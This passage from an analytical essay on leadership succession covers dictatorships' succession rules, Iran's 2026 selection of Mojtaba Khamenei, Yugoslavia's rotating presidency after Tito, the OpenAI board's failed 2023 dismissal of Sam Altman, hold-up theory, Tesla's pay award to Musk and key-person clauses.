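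Dictators who already feel safe may be more willing to accept a succession rule, which would produce the same pattern even if the rule had no effect. Frantz and Stein tried to address this with instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that influences whether a country has a succession rule but has no other connection with coups, and it uses only the differences in rules that this factor explains. The result depends on the assumption that no other connection exists, which is hard to verify.

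The effect of a succession rule also depends on whom it names. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng, 2021) studied the constitutions of African autocracies and found that peaceful transitions were more likely where the vice president was the formal successor. A vice president has resources of his own, which discourage other factions from challenging him when the leader dies. Meng argues that naming someone without a power base is ineffective.

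This is surprising given the crown-prince problem, because the resources that help a vice president take office peacefully would also help him carry out a coup. Meng argues that constitutional rules also reduce the threat of a coup. They may give a vice president a claim to office, as birth order did for an eldest son, so that he doesn't have to take it by force.

Constitutional rules do less to deter people who want to abolish the whole system. In *Political Institutions and Coups in Dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth (2021) found that institutions such as parties and legislatures reduced the risk of coups meant to reshuffle the leadership, but not of coups meant to overthrow the regime. Reshuffling coups made up less than 38% of all attempts. Succession rules probably have a similar limit, because they give a colonel no reason to wait if he isn't in line for promotion.

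A dictator may also scrap the rule. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping set term limits for China's leaders and favoured more collective leadership to make future successions orderly. Xi Jinping has ended both, according to Prospect.

### Loyalty against competence

Meng's findings support giving a deputy real power, but many dictators are unwilling to do so. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin offer an explanation in their 2011 article *Dictators and Their Viziers*. In their model, the ruler's enemies may try to recruit his deputy. An able deputy can tell which plots are likely to succeed, so he is most tempted to join those. A mediocre deputy is worse at judging a plot's chances, so joining one is riskier for him.

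An able deputy's judgement makes him dangerous to a ruler even if he is no more ambitious and no less honest than a mediocre one. A secure ruler can accept that danger in return for better advice, while a weak ruler is more inclined to give up competence for loyalty. Weak rulers are therefore the least likely to have a capable successor at hand, though they are the most likely to need one. They would benefit most from the design Meng recommends but may also find it hardest to introduce.

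Baunov's *Life After Caesar* (2015) calls the choice of people around such rulers a form of negative selection. One example is Venezuela, where Nicolás Maduro succeeded Hugo Chávez in 2013. By Baunov's account, Maduro tried to preserve Chávez's system without his charisma or popularity, and within two years the country had food queues, a collapsing currency and harsher repression. Baunov argues that oil prices were not the main cause, since they fell only in the second half of 2014. Chávez may still deserve some of the blame, because the policies that failed under Maduro were largely his.

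### How a regime outlives its ruler

A weak successor does not usually bring down the regime, at least not quickly. *When Dictators Die*, a 2016 article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, examined the 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived the death in 92% of cases.

The coordination problem helps explain this. Members of the elite know that they could lose everything in a fight, so they have a strong interest in agreeing quickly on a successor, even an unimpressive one. But the figure probably makes dictatorships look sturdier than they are. Dictators who die in office have avoided being removed, and their regimes are likely to be stronger than average.

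Survival here means that the same group keeps power, even if it changes its policies. The old policies may have depended on the dead leader's personal authority. A successor without that authority has to win support in other ways, such as by easing repression or letting people trade more freely. Baunov points to the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao, where the Communist Party stayed in power but governed differently. A regime can therefore be very likely to survive its ruler's death even though, as Jones and Olken found, economic growth often changes afterwards.

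Reforming successors can't always control how far the change goes. Baunov's list of countries where a dictator's heirs liberalised also includes Spain, Portugal and Taiwan, all of which became democracies.

### Iran in 2026

Assassination tests a succession procedure more severely than natural death, since the attackers may also try to kill the successor. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, March 6, 2026*, a historian's blog post written during the US-Israeli war with Iran, argues that the effect of killing a ruler depends on whether officials are tied to the ruler personally or answer to an office. This is close to Weber's distinction between charismatic and legal authority. Cyrus the Younger's revolt in ancient Persia rested on personal ties, and it collapsed when he died at the Battle of Cunaxa in 401 BC, although large parts of his army were undefeated. Where officials answer to an office, killing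 its holder causes only brief confusion.

Iran's supreme leader has personal power on the scale of a dictator's, but the constitution sets out how to replace him. He holds office for life, outranks the elected president and has the final say over the armed forces. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, appoints him and can dismiss him. If the office falls vacant, Article 111 of the constitution provides for a temporary council to lead the country until the Assembly appoints a new leader. The council consists of the president, the head of the judiciary and a jurist from the Guardian Council, which reviews legislation.

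This arrangement addresses the coordination problem without the leader having to name an heir. Everyone knows in advance which body will choose the successor, but no individual has an official claim that could make him dangerous to the leader.

On 28 February 2026, US and Israeli strikes on Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, who had been supreme leader since 1989. A three-member council took over temporarily. On 3 March, the Assembly held two meetings online, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in Mint's *Mojtaba named Iran’s new Supreme Leader after wartime killing of Ali Khamenei?*. The Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, pressed strongly for Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him. Some clerics worried that announcing Mojtaba's name would expose him to attack.

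Israel bombed a building in the city of Qom where the Assembly had planned to meet, though it was reportedly empty. *Irán elige a Mojtaba Jamenei como nuevo líder supremo* (Miguel, 2026) reports that, according to Iranian state television, another attack killed staff and guards at the offices of the Assembly's secretariat. *Mojtaba Khamenei* (Al Mahmoud, 2026) reports that an Israeli army representative also threatened anyone who took part in choosing the successor.

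The Assembly chose Mojtaba on 8 March, eight days after his father's death, and announced the result just after midnight in Tehran. Business Today's *Iran leadership change* reports that the Assembly's statement cited a "decisive vote". According to official accounts, 59 of the 88 members attended and 49 voted for him, or 83% of those present and 56% of the full Assembly. These figures appear in *Iran’s new proof that Mojtaba is alive falls flat again* (Azarmehr, 2026), a hostile commentary that questions whether official footage of the meeting is genuine.

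The procedure worked as a way of filling the office under attack. The Assembly had chosen a supreme leader only once before, in 1989, and this time it did so in just over a week while its buildings were under bombardment. The same regime was still in power nine months later. That fits ACOUP's argument, although the procedure may not be the only reason the regime survived, since the Guards had the weapons to hold the country together anyway.

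It is much less clear that the Assembly chose freely. Mojtaba was a 56-year-old mid-ranking cleric who had never held a government post, and Iran had overthrown a hereditary monarchy in 1979. But he had close ties to the Guards, and observers believed he was already second-in-command in his father's office, according to an AFP report in Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. Iran may therefore have had an unofficial crown prince all along, although its constitution doesn't require one.

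It is also unclear how much power passed to him. Mojtaba had not appeared in public by December, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?*. The strikes that killed his father had reportedly injured him seriously. Iranian officials insisted that he was alive and governing, and said he was absent for security reasons, but President Masoud Pezeshkian spoke of difficulties in communicating with him. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) concluded in July that a group of military, religious and civilian figures was making the decisions.

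The reported injury suggests that one attack can remove a leader and his likely successors if they are in the same place, largely regardless of how the succession rule is worded. In early March, President Donald Trump said that the strikes had killed many of the people his administration had thought might succeed Khamenei. The United States guards against this by keeping a "designated survivor" in the line of succession away from events such as the State of the Union address.

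A supreme leader's incapacity may be harder to handle under Iran's constitution than his death. The Assembly can declare him unable to do his job, which would bring back the temporary council under Article 111. No such declaration had been announced as of mid-November, according to Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?*. A death is hard to conceal for long, but outsiders can judge a hidden leader's fitness to govern only from the word of the few people who see him, and those people may benefit from his staying in office. Decisions of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence policy, take effect only when the supreme leader confirms them. Whoever carries messages to and from Mojtaba therefore has considerable influence, even if Mojtaba is well.

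## Yugoslavia's rotating presidency after Tito

Yugoslavia, a communist federation of six republics, made a committee the permanent successor to Josip Broz Tito, who had led the country since the Second World War. Iran's temporary council, by contrast, governs only until the clerics choose a new leader. The Yugoslav committee took over on the day Tito died in May 1980. Eleven years later, its members could not agree on who should chair it, and the country was breaking up.

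### What Tito did

Tito's offices could pass to other people. He became prime minister and defence minister in 1945 and president in 1953, according to *The Highest Executive Authorities of Yugoslavia* (1980). He also headed the League of Communists, the only legal party, and commanded the armed forces.

Tito's authority was harder to pass on, because it came from leading the Partisans, the resistance army that drove out the Germans. Stipe Mesić, the Croatian politician who was the committee's last chair, says in JusticeInfo's *Final Yugoslav president 'knew I would be last'* that Tito's charisma, the single party, and an army that listened to both held the country together. By this account, Tito was one of the three supports and helped control the other two.

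He used this authority to settle disputes between the republics. In 1971 he suppressed a Croatian national movement for more self-government and purged the Croatian party leaders who had tolerated it. He soon purged reformers from Serbia's party too. Yet, as Dragović-Soso points out in *Why Did Yugoslavia Disintegrate?*, the 1974 constitution granted most of Croatia's constitutional demands. Tito could punish politicians in both republics and then impose a compromise, and nobody could overrule him.

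The purges also removed people who might have helped to run the country after Tito. A US assessment from his last years, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, describes his deputy in the party, Stane Dolanc, as trying to make up for Tito's decline but lacking the power to impose his will on the other leaders. Dolanc once complained at a meeting of the state presidency that the interior minister's police were overzealous, apparently without effect.

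### The design of 1974

Yugoslavia created a collective Presidency in 1971. An official account, *The Presidency of the Socialist Federal Republic of Yugoslavia* (1973), explained that the republics and provinces needed a better position and more responsibility in federal affairs. The 1974 constitution, reproduced in English in Wikisource's *Constitution of Yugoslavia (1974)*, reduced the Presidency to nine members. Six represented the republics, and two represented Serbia's autonomous provinces, Kosovo and Vojvodina. The head of the Communist party held the ninth seat until 1988.

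Tito was exempt from the new system. Article 333 named him and allowed parliament to elect him President of the Republic for an unlimited term, and he chaired the Presidency while he held that office. After him, the members would take one-year turns as chair.

| Feature | Danger it guarded against |
|---|---|
| One seat for each republic and province, whatever its population | Domination by Serbia, the largest republic |
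| Members elected by their home assemblies | Members who put the federal government before their own republic |
| A new chair every year, in a fixed order | A second Tito, or one nation keeping the top post |
| Vice-president becomes chair automatically when Tito's office ends | A struggle over the succession |
| Decisions by agreement | Some republics outvoting the others |

The constitution mentions equality between the nations as a purpose of the Presidency. The other dangers in the table are inferred from how the rules worked. Rotation also avoided the crown-prince problem, because there was no single heir and nobody would hold the chair for long.

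Under Article 330, the members were to work by "adjustment of views" and the Presidency was to set its own voting rules. By 1991 a decision needed five of the eight votes, though the requirement was stricter elsewhere in the federal system. Šturanović (2024), in *Federalizam po Ustavu SFRJ iz 1974. godine*, argues that the need for consensus gave every republic and province a veto and so blocked decisions.

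The drafters did foresee a deadlock between the Presidency and a chamber of parliament over a measure the Presidency considered indispensable. Article 319 gave them up to six months to reconcile their views. If they reopened the question and still disagreed after another three months, the chamber was dissolved and the Presidency's term ended. The constitution had no similar procedure for a split within the Presidency. Even if a similar procedure had ended the members' terms, the same eight assemblies would have chosen their replacements.

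### From Tito's death to the blocked election

The formal handover went smoothly. Tito died on 4 May 1980, and the vice-president, Lazar Koliševski of Macedonia, became chair for the eleven days that remained of his one-year term. The chair then passed to another member each May.

The US Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate 15-73* (1973) called Yugoslavia deeply troubled but judged that the federation would probably outlast Tito. Five years after his death, the CIA's *Yugoslavia* found that the country had defied the most pessimistic predictions. It also quoted Hamdija Pozderac, a senior party official, who in 1984 compared the leadership to a choir "with no conductor and everyone singing in a different key".

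The disagreement was partly about the constitution. According to *Political Debates, 1980-89*, a chapter in a history of Yugoslav federalism, politicians in Serbia and Bosnia were already calling for stronger federal agencies and less autonomy for the party organisations in Kosovo and Vojvodina by the summer of 1981. Others opposed centralisation, and changing the system required the consent of those who benefited from it.

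Slobodan Milošević, who took over Serbia's party in 1987, got around the division of power in the Presidency. He backed mass demonstrations that forced Vojvodina's leaders to resign in 1988, and Serbia also brought Kosovo under its control. Both provinces kept their seats in the Presidency, but their members now generally voted with Serbia, as did Montenegro's. Serbia could therefore usually count on four of the eight votes, with the other four held by the remaining republics.

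Serbia and its provinces had about 9 million of the country's 24 million people, or 38%, and three of the presidency's eight seats, which is almost exactly the same share. Montenegro's seat gave them a fourth vote. Decisions needed five, so the four together could block any decision but could not pass one alone. The other four republics were in the same position.

The Presidency could still reach agreement if its members were patient. Janez Drnovšek of Slovenia, who chaired it in 1989–90, recalls that it passed an amnesty for political prisoners after numerous attempts and many sessions. Agreement was much harder in an emergency. On 9 March 1991, during large opposition demonstrations in Belgrade, officials telephoned Drnovšek at dinner for his vote on using the army against the protesters. He recalls that he refused at once and rang Mesić to warn him, and that Mesić also voted against it.

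Days later the Presidency rejected martial law. The chair, Borisav Jović of Serbia, resigned, and two of his allies followed. On 18 March Serbia's parliament voted 207 to 9 to dismiss Riza Sapunxhiu, the member for Kosovo, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). That would have left four members, too few for a *quorum*, the minimum number who must take part for decisions to be valid. Macedonia's member, Vasil Tupurkovski, said that Serbia had no right to dismiss Sapunxhiu and that the constitution did not provide for a vacuum in the Presidency. Jović and one ally later withdrew their resignations, and new members took the other two seats, according to Serbian Digest's *The Chronology of Disintegration*.

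On 15 May it was Croatia's turn to provide the chair. Its member was Mesić, whose government wanted either a much looser federation or independence. The members for Croatia, Slovenia, Macedonia and Bosnia voted for him, those for Serbia, Kosovo and Vojvodina voted against, and Montenegro abstained. The Los Angeles Times' *Serbs Again Block Croatian as President* (1991) reported the result as 4–3, one vote short.

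Montenegro's delegate was temporary and said he could not vote because parliament had not yet confirmed the permanent member. Parliament did so the next day, but a second session on 17 May also ended in stalemate. Mesić and the members for Slovenia and Macedonia walked out. Yugoslavia now had no head of state, and the Los Angeles Times' *Yugoslavia Leadership Falls Apart* (1991) called the events a virtual coup by Serbia.

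The Presidency inherited Tito's formal powers, including command of the army and the appointment of generals, but it could use them only when five members agreed. Republics that disagreed had been able to take the dispute to Tito, who had authority over them, but after his death the final decision lay with a committee of their own representatives. Even the rotation depended on agreement, because the members still had to elect the person next on the schedule.

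The vacancy alone did not destroy the country. Under pressure from the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, the Serbian bloc gave way and Mesić took office in July. By then Slovenia and Croatia had declared independence and fighting had begun. Mesić held the post until December but could not stop the break-up. If Montenegro had voted for him in May, the outcome would probably have been similar, since a chair without a reliable majority could decide very little.

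### Did Yugoslavia collapse because it lost Tito?

None of the five groups of explanations for Yugoslavia's collapse in Dragović-Soso's survey of the scholarship rests on Tito's death alone. He died eleven years before the collapse in 1991, when he would have been nearly 100. A more plausible claim is that Yugoslavia needed someone with the authority to impose settlements and no longer had anyone. Dragović-Soso accepts a modest version of this, writing that competition between the republics became more important in the 1980s without Tito as "the ultimate arbiter".

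The legal scholar Vojin Dimitrijević blames the 1974 constitution, which he argues paralysed federal decision-making and made the republics the only real centres of power. This fits the claim about Tito quite well, since a leader who can overrule everyone can make an unworkable constitution look workable. The political scientist Valerie Bunce also blames institutions, but her comparison with the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia fits that claim less well. Those two communist federations broke up at about the same time as Yugoslavia, though neither had recently lost a founder like Tito. Bunce argues that in all three countries the federal system had given the republics the leaders, borders and institutions they needed to become independent states.

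Others emphasise the economy. Yugoslavia's foreign debt was approaching $20 billion in the early 1980s, and Western lenders demanded austerity. Susan Woodward argues that this turned ordinary arguments about budgets into arguments about the constitution, as republics refused to meet their tax obligations to the federation. The Los Angeles Times' *Maneuverings at Party Central Committee Meeting* reported that by October 1988 inflation had reached 217% a year and the government had frozen wages at an average of about $100 a month. John Allcock adds that by the time federal commissions concluded that economic reform required political reform, the republics' interests had moved too far apart. The economic decline began in 1979, and much of the borrowing took place under Tito, so he would have faced this crisis too had he lived.

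The end of the Cold War made Yugoslavia less important to the West and discredited the party that had held it together. David Chandler argues that American officials then weakened the federal government by putting democracy ahead of unity, which encouraged Slovenia and Croatia to leave. Sabrina Ramet thinks almost the opposite, that Western support for a united Yugoslavia encouraged Milošević to use force. Both arguments are mainly about the last two years, when the Presidency was already badly divided. The change in domestic politics probably mattered more. In 1990 the republics held multiparty elections but the federation did not, so the politicians with a fresh mandate each answered to a single republic.

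Many scholars put most of the blame on those politicians. Louis Sell writes that Yugoslavia "did not die a natural death; it was murdered", and holds Milošević more responsible than any other leader. Lenard Cohen spreads the blame across the republics' leaders, and Woodward argues that Slovenia's Milan Kučan was the first to attack the arrangements that had kept the country stable. The historian Dennison Rusinow thinks the break-up became inevitable only shortly before it happened.

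This explanation is the easiest to connect with Tito's absence. In 1971 he could remove the leaders of Croatia's party, but in 1988 nobody could remove Milošević. This suggests that a leader with Tito's authority would have had a better chance of containing the disputes that debt and the fall of communism would have produced under anyone, though even such a leader might not have saved the country. Tito is partly responsible for the lack of one, since he had purged capable politicians and backed a constitution that relied on their successors to agree.

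### Why rotation works in Switzerland

Switzerland also has a collective government whose chair changes every year. Its Federal Council has had seven members since 1848, each running a government department, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *A collegiate group since 1848*. The order of rotation is less formal than Yugoslavia's was. Parliament elects the president each December, and Swissinfo describes an unwritten rule that councillors take turns in order of seniority. Parliament could pass someone over, as the Yugoslav Presidency passed over Mesić.

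This causes little trouble partly because the post carries so little power. The whole Council is the head of state, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Role of the President of the Swiss Confederation*, and the president mostly chairs meetings, mediates disputes and gives speeches. Guy Parmelin, president for 2026, is also the economics minister. A rival party would gain little by keeping him out of the presidency. The chair of the Yugoslav Presidency, by contrast, commanded the armed forces on its behalf, which mattered a great deal in May 1991, when soldiers stood between Croatian police and armed Serbs.

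Members of the two bodies also depended on different people for their jobs. The 246 members of the national parliament elect the whole Swiss Council every four years, as Wikipedia's *Federal Council (Switzerland)* notes, so a councillor needs support from well beyond one canton. A member of the Yugoslav Presidency needed only the home assembly's support, and Serbia's treatment of Sapunxhiu gave the others good reason to fear losing it.

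Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council cannot tie if everyone votes, but Yugoslavia's eight-member Presidency could. An odd number of members might have produced a decision in Belgrade, but it would not have made the losing side obey it. If the Swiss Council cannot meet, its president may decide alone, according to government guidance quoted by The Local. Yugoslavia's chair could act for an absent Presidency in an emergency, but only with powers it had authorised.

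Switzerland is also richer than Yugoslavia was, and none of its cantons is trying to leave, so its system has not faced the same strain. But its councillors do disagree, and they don't have the final say. Federal legislation needs the consent of both chambers of parliament and sometimes of the voters, according to the Swiss Spectator. Parliament and the voters can settle a question that divides the Council, which only Tito had been able to do in Yugoslavia.

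## OpenAI's failed dismissal of its chief executive in 2023

In November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, as they were legally entitled to do. Four days later the board agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had dismissed him gave up their seats. Yugoslavia's Presidency could not use the powers it inherited from Tito because its members disagreed, but OpenAI's board failed even though it had a majority.

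### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a profit-making business in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board governed both. Its independent directors owned no shares in the business, so they were free to put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without notice.

On Friday 17 November the majority dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the directors' work. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. She already led research, product and safety, and the board expected a "seamless transition". The majority also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company that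 evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, reportedly heard the news a minute before the public.

Murati spent the weekend trying to bring Altman back. The directors reportedly offered the job to two other technology executives, who declined, and approached the rival company Anthropic about a merger, which its chief executive refused. On Sunday they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive responded the same day in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), announcing that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

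By Monday most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Their letter, quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*, said Microsoft had promised jobs for all of them. Vance, Ludlow and Savov reported in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft* that about 600 of roughly 770 employees had signed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the number later reached 745, or 97%, though the Associated Press could not confirm that every signatory worked at OpenAI. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped to dismiss Altman and now publicly regretted it.

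The staff also had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt.

Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair, the economist Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board. Altman did not immediately get his board seat back, and he accepted an outside investigation into his conduct. The share sale went ahead.

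### Why the board could not use its power

The directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone work for his replacement. They tried two replacements in three days. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, the first, Murati, wanted Altman back, and the second, Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing.

An engineer who resigns alone does a company little harm and may give up valuable shares. If nearly everyone else is leaving, those shares will soon be worth little, so staying is no safer. Each employee's best choice therefore depends on what the others do, much as it does for generals and ministers around a ruler with no heir. The letter showed everyone at OpenAI that their colleagues were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer of jobs meant they could leave together.

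Microsoft's offer also weakened the board's last resort, which was to let OpenAI collapse. Directors who answer to a mission might prefer losing the company to leaving it under the wrong leader, and the staff alleged in their letter that the board had described OpenAI's destruction as consistent with its mission. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would develop the same technology under Altman, without a nonprofit board above them. Microsoft had less to fear from a collapse because, according to Nadella, its contract with OpenAI already gave it "full access to everything we need".

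### The theory of hold-up and entrenchment

Hold-up becomes possible when one side has invested in something that is worth much less without the other side, and no contract settles in advance how they will share the value. For a company and its chief executive, a simple formula gives the limit:

most the executive can extract = value with the executive − value with the best substitute + cost of the change

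Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its chief executive and $90 million under the best available substitute, and replacing him costs $5 million. The owners gain by dismissing him only if his excess pay and bad decisions cost them more than $15 million.

In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that managers can widen this gap deliberately. Suppose the executive can choose between two projects. The first adds $10 million to the company's value whoever runs it, while the second adds $8 million under him but only $2 million under anyone else. The owners would prefer the first, but he may prefer the second because the amount he can extract would rise from $15 million to $21 million.

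This argument assumes that the owners can dismiss the manager and will do so when it is profitable, but cannot control his choice of projects beforehand. It also assumes that he can bargain for a share of the gap, which he cannot do if everyone knows he would stay anyway.

OpenAI's closest equivalent to such an investment was Altman's relationship with investors. He began courting Microsoft in 2018, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), a Chinese magazine article based on a book by journalist Karen Hao. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, had doubts, and OpenAI's researchers trained a larger language model partly to win him over. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. A successor would inherit the contract with Microsoft but might not have the same trust from investors.

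The theory fits this case badly in other ways. OpenAI needed the money to train its models, so raising it is poor evidence that Altman was trying to entrench himself. He owned no shares directly, and he came out of the crisis with his job and a new board rather than higher pay. The manager in Shleifer and Vishny's theory bargains alone, whereas much of the leverage in Altman's case belonged to the staff and Microsoft. The theory also concerns owners who want to protect their wealth, but OpenAI's independent directors had no wealth in the company.

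### Was Altman really so hard to replace?

The strongest evidence that Altman was hard to replace comes from people who had complained about him. Sutskever testified in 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had weighed concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Yet both signed the letter demanding his return, Murati first, according to the Chinese article. They may have concluded that the company could not survive without him.

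But employees had other reasons to sign. The share sale gave many of them a direct interest in ending the crisis quickly. Sutskever's own stake was worth about $7 billion by 2026, according to his testimony in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, though, so money was evidently not his only motive. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Signing also committed employees to little, because the letter said only that they "may choose to resign". Probably fewer than 97% would therefore have left.

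The board also handled the dismissal badly. The law firm WilmerHale investigated it for the new board, interviewing dozens of witnesses and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report itself. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion after a breakdown of trust, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had rushed the decision, had not warned important stakeholders, conducted a full inquiry or let Altman respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. Taylor said the review also concluded that they had acted in good faith, according to OODAloop (2024).

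The participants still disagree about whether the dismissal was justified. In testimony reported by Newsday, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Altman denied trying to deceive the board and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News. Some witnesses blamed the board's mistakes on bad legal advice. Experts quoted in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause.

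A patient board with published evidence and a willing successor might have succeeded in dismissing Altman, though nobody can test this. He would have been hard to dismiss even without exceptional talent, because employees and investors each expected the others to follow him, and the board gave them no reason to expect otherwise.

### OpenAI's power to dismiss today

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business, OpenAI Group, and controls it through a special class of shares. As long as the Foundation holds those shares, its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. The Foundation made the same commitments on appointment and removal to Delaware, according to Delaware News (2025), and OpenAI says the Foundation can replace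 directors "at any time". Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that the Foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive.

The company's directors can in turn dismiss the chief executive, as corporate boards normally can. So on paper the Foundation has about as much power as the old board had, though it now acts through a second board.

In practice the two boards overlap heavily. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described them as virtually identical at the time and said their members largely deferred to Altman, who sits on the Foundation's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted the critic Robert Weissman calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The 2023 dismissal was arguably such an attempt, but its failure supports his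 doubts.

Delaware also required the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. One is Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. According to the OpenAI Foundation, another is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Most directors still serve on both boards. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both ahead of a possible stock market listing in 2027.

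*Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. Otherwise, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe to release. The committee's power may be easier to use than dismissal, because it lets directors correct a decision without removing the person the staff might follow. But employees and investors together owned about 47% of the company after the restructuring, so they might still resist a dismissal that threatened the share price.

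### Tesla's pay award to Elon Musk

OpenAI's directors learned how much harm losing their chief executive might do only after they had dismissed him, whereas Tesla's directors openly used the prospect of such harm as a reason to pay theirs more. In September 2025 they proposed giving Elon Musk up to about 424 million shares, roughly 12% of the company, in twelve instalments over ten years. He would earn each instalment only if Tesla reached a set market value, from $2 trillion for the first to $8.5 trillion for the last, and met a business target such as delivering a million robots. At $8.5 trillion, the whole award would be worth about $1 trillion. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders in a letter that October that Musk might give up his post if they rejected the award.

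In November, more than 75% of the votes cast were in favour of the award. The shareholder advisers ISS and Glass Lewis had recommended voting against it. Norway's sovereign wealth fund opposed it because of its size, the dilution of other shareholders and its failure to reduce key-person risk. The award requires Musk to help plan his succession only as a condition of the last two instalments.

This looks like hold-up, since Musk already had the job and had said he would rather build AI products elsewhere unless he had about a quarter of Tesla's votes. But he earns nothing from the award unless Tesla grows enormously, and leaving would have been expensive for him too, because he already owned shares worth well over $100 billion. The award may also increase Tesla's dependence on him, which it is supposed to manage, because each instalment gives him more votes and makes him harder to dismiss.

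### Tested deputies and key-person clauses

A capable deputy can reduce how much an executive can extract through hold-up. In the earlier example, suppose the company would be worth $97 million under a deputy instead of $90 million, and replacing the executive would cost $2 million instead of $5 million. By the hold-up formula, the most the executive could extract would fall from $15 million to $5 million.

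OpenAI seemed to have such a deputy in Murati. She knew the company and ran most of its technical work, but the board had not established whether she would lead it against Altman's wishes or whether the staff would accept her. A better test would put the deputy in charge during a planned absence, with authority to make decisions and negotiate with investors, though it would not show whether people would obey the deputy after a hostile dismissal. Directors could privately ask the deputy about taking over, but the question might leak. The crown-prince problem also applies, because a deputy who expects the job has a motive to report the chief executive's failings. Deputies also leave, as Sutskever and Murati both had by the end of 2024.

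Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned on 12 November 2026 after 33 years in charge. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, took over the same day while the board looked for a permanent successor. The shares still fell by more than 14% before recovering part of the loss, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). Investors were also reacting to a board inquiry and other bad news, so the fall does not measure Huang's value. With an experienced deputy ready, Nvidia had someone in charge at once, but it could not persuade investors that she was as good as Huang. Huang also did not resist leaving, which makes this an easier test than OpenAI's.

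A *key-person clause* protects outsiders who rely on a particular executive. In an investment fund's contract, the clause names the managers whose judgement the investors are paying for. If those managers leave or no longer give the fund enough of their time, the fund must stop making new investments until the investors approve a replacement. The investors often have about 180 days to decide, after which the suspension may become permanent. Some loan agreements have a similar clause that lets the lender demand early repayment.

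Such a clause requires the parties to identify the key people in advance and agree what happens if they leave. This makes investors less likely to panic, but it doesn't help the company find a substitute. It can also strengthen the executive's bargaining position. In the example, if his departure allowed a lender to demand repayment, costing the company another $10 million, the most he could extract would rise from $15 million to $25 million. OpenAI's share sale had a similar effect without any known clause, because employees could expect to lose money if Altman did not return.

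The contract can reduce this danger by exempting dismissals by the board, or by keeping the money available for six months under a deputy whom the investors have already approved. Investors may resist an exemption, since a dismissal can hurt them as much as a resignation. Approving the deputy in advance gives them some protection and lets the board act without first asking their permission.

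## Open-source software kept up by one or two people

A company can pay a deputy to learn the chief executive's job, but much of the open-source software that companies rely on has nobody to pay for a deputy. Anyone may copy, use and change this software for free, and its *maintainers*, many of them volunteers, review proposed changes, fix faults and publish new versions. Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, give the example of OpenSSL, an encryption library that two-thirds of web servers used. A single developer maintained it until 2014, when a bug called Heartbleed affected millions of sites.

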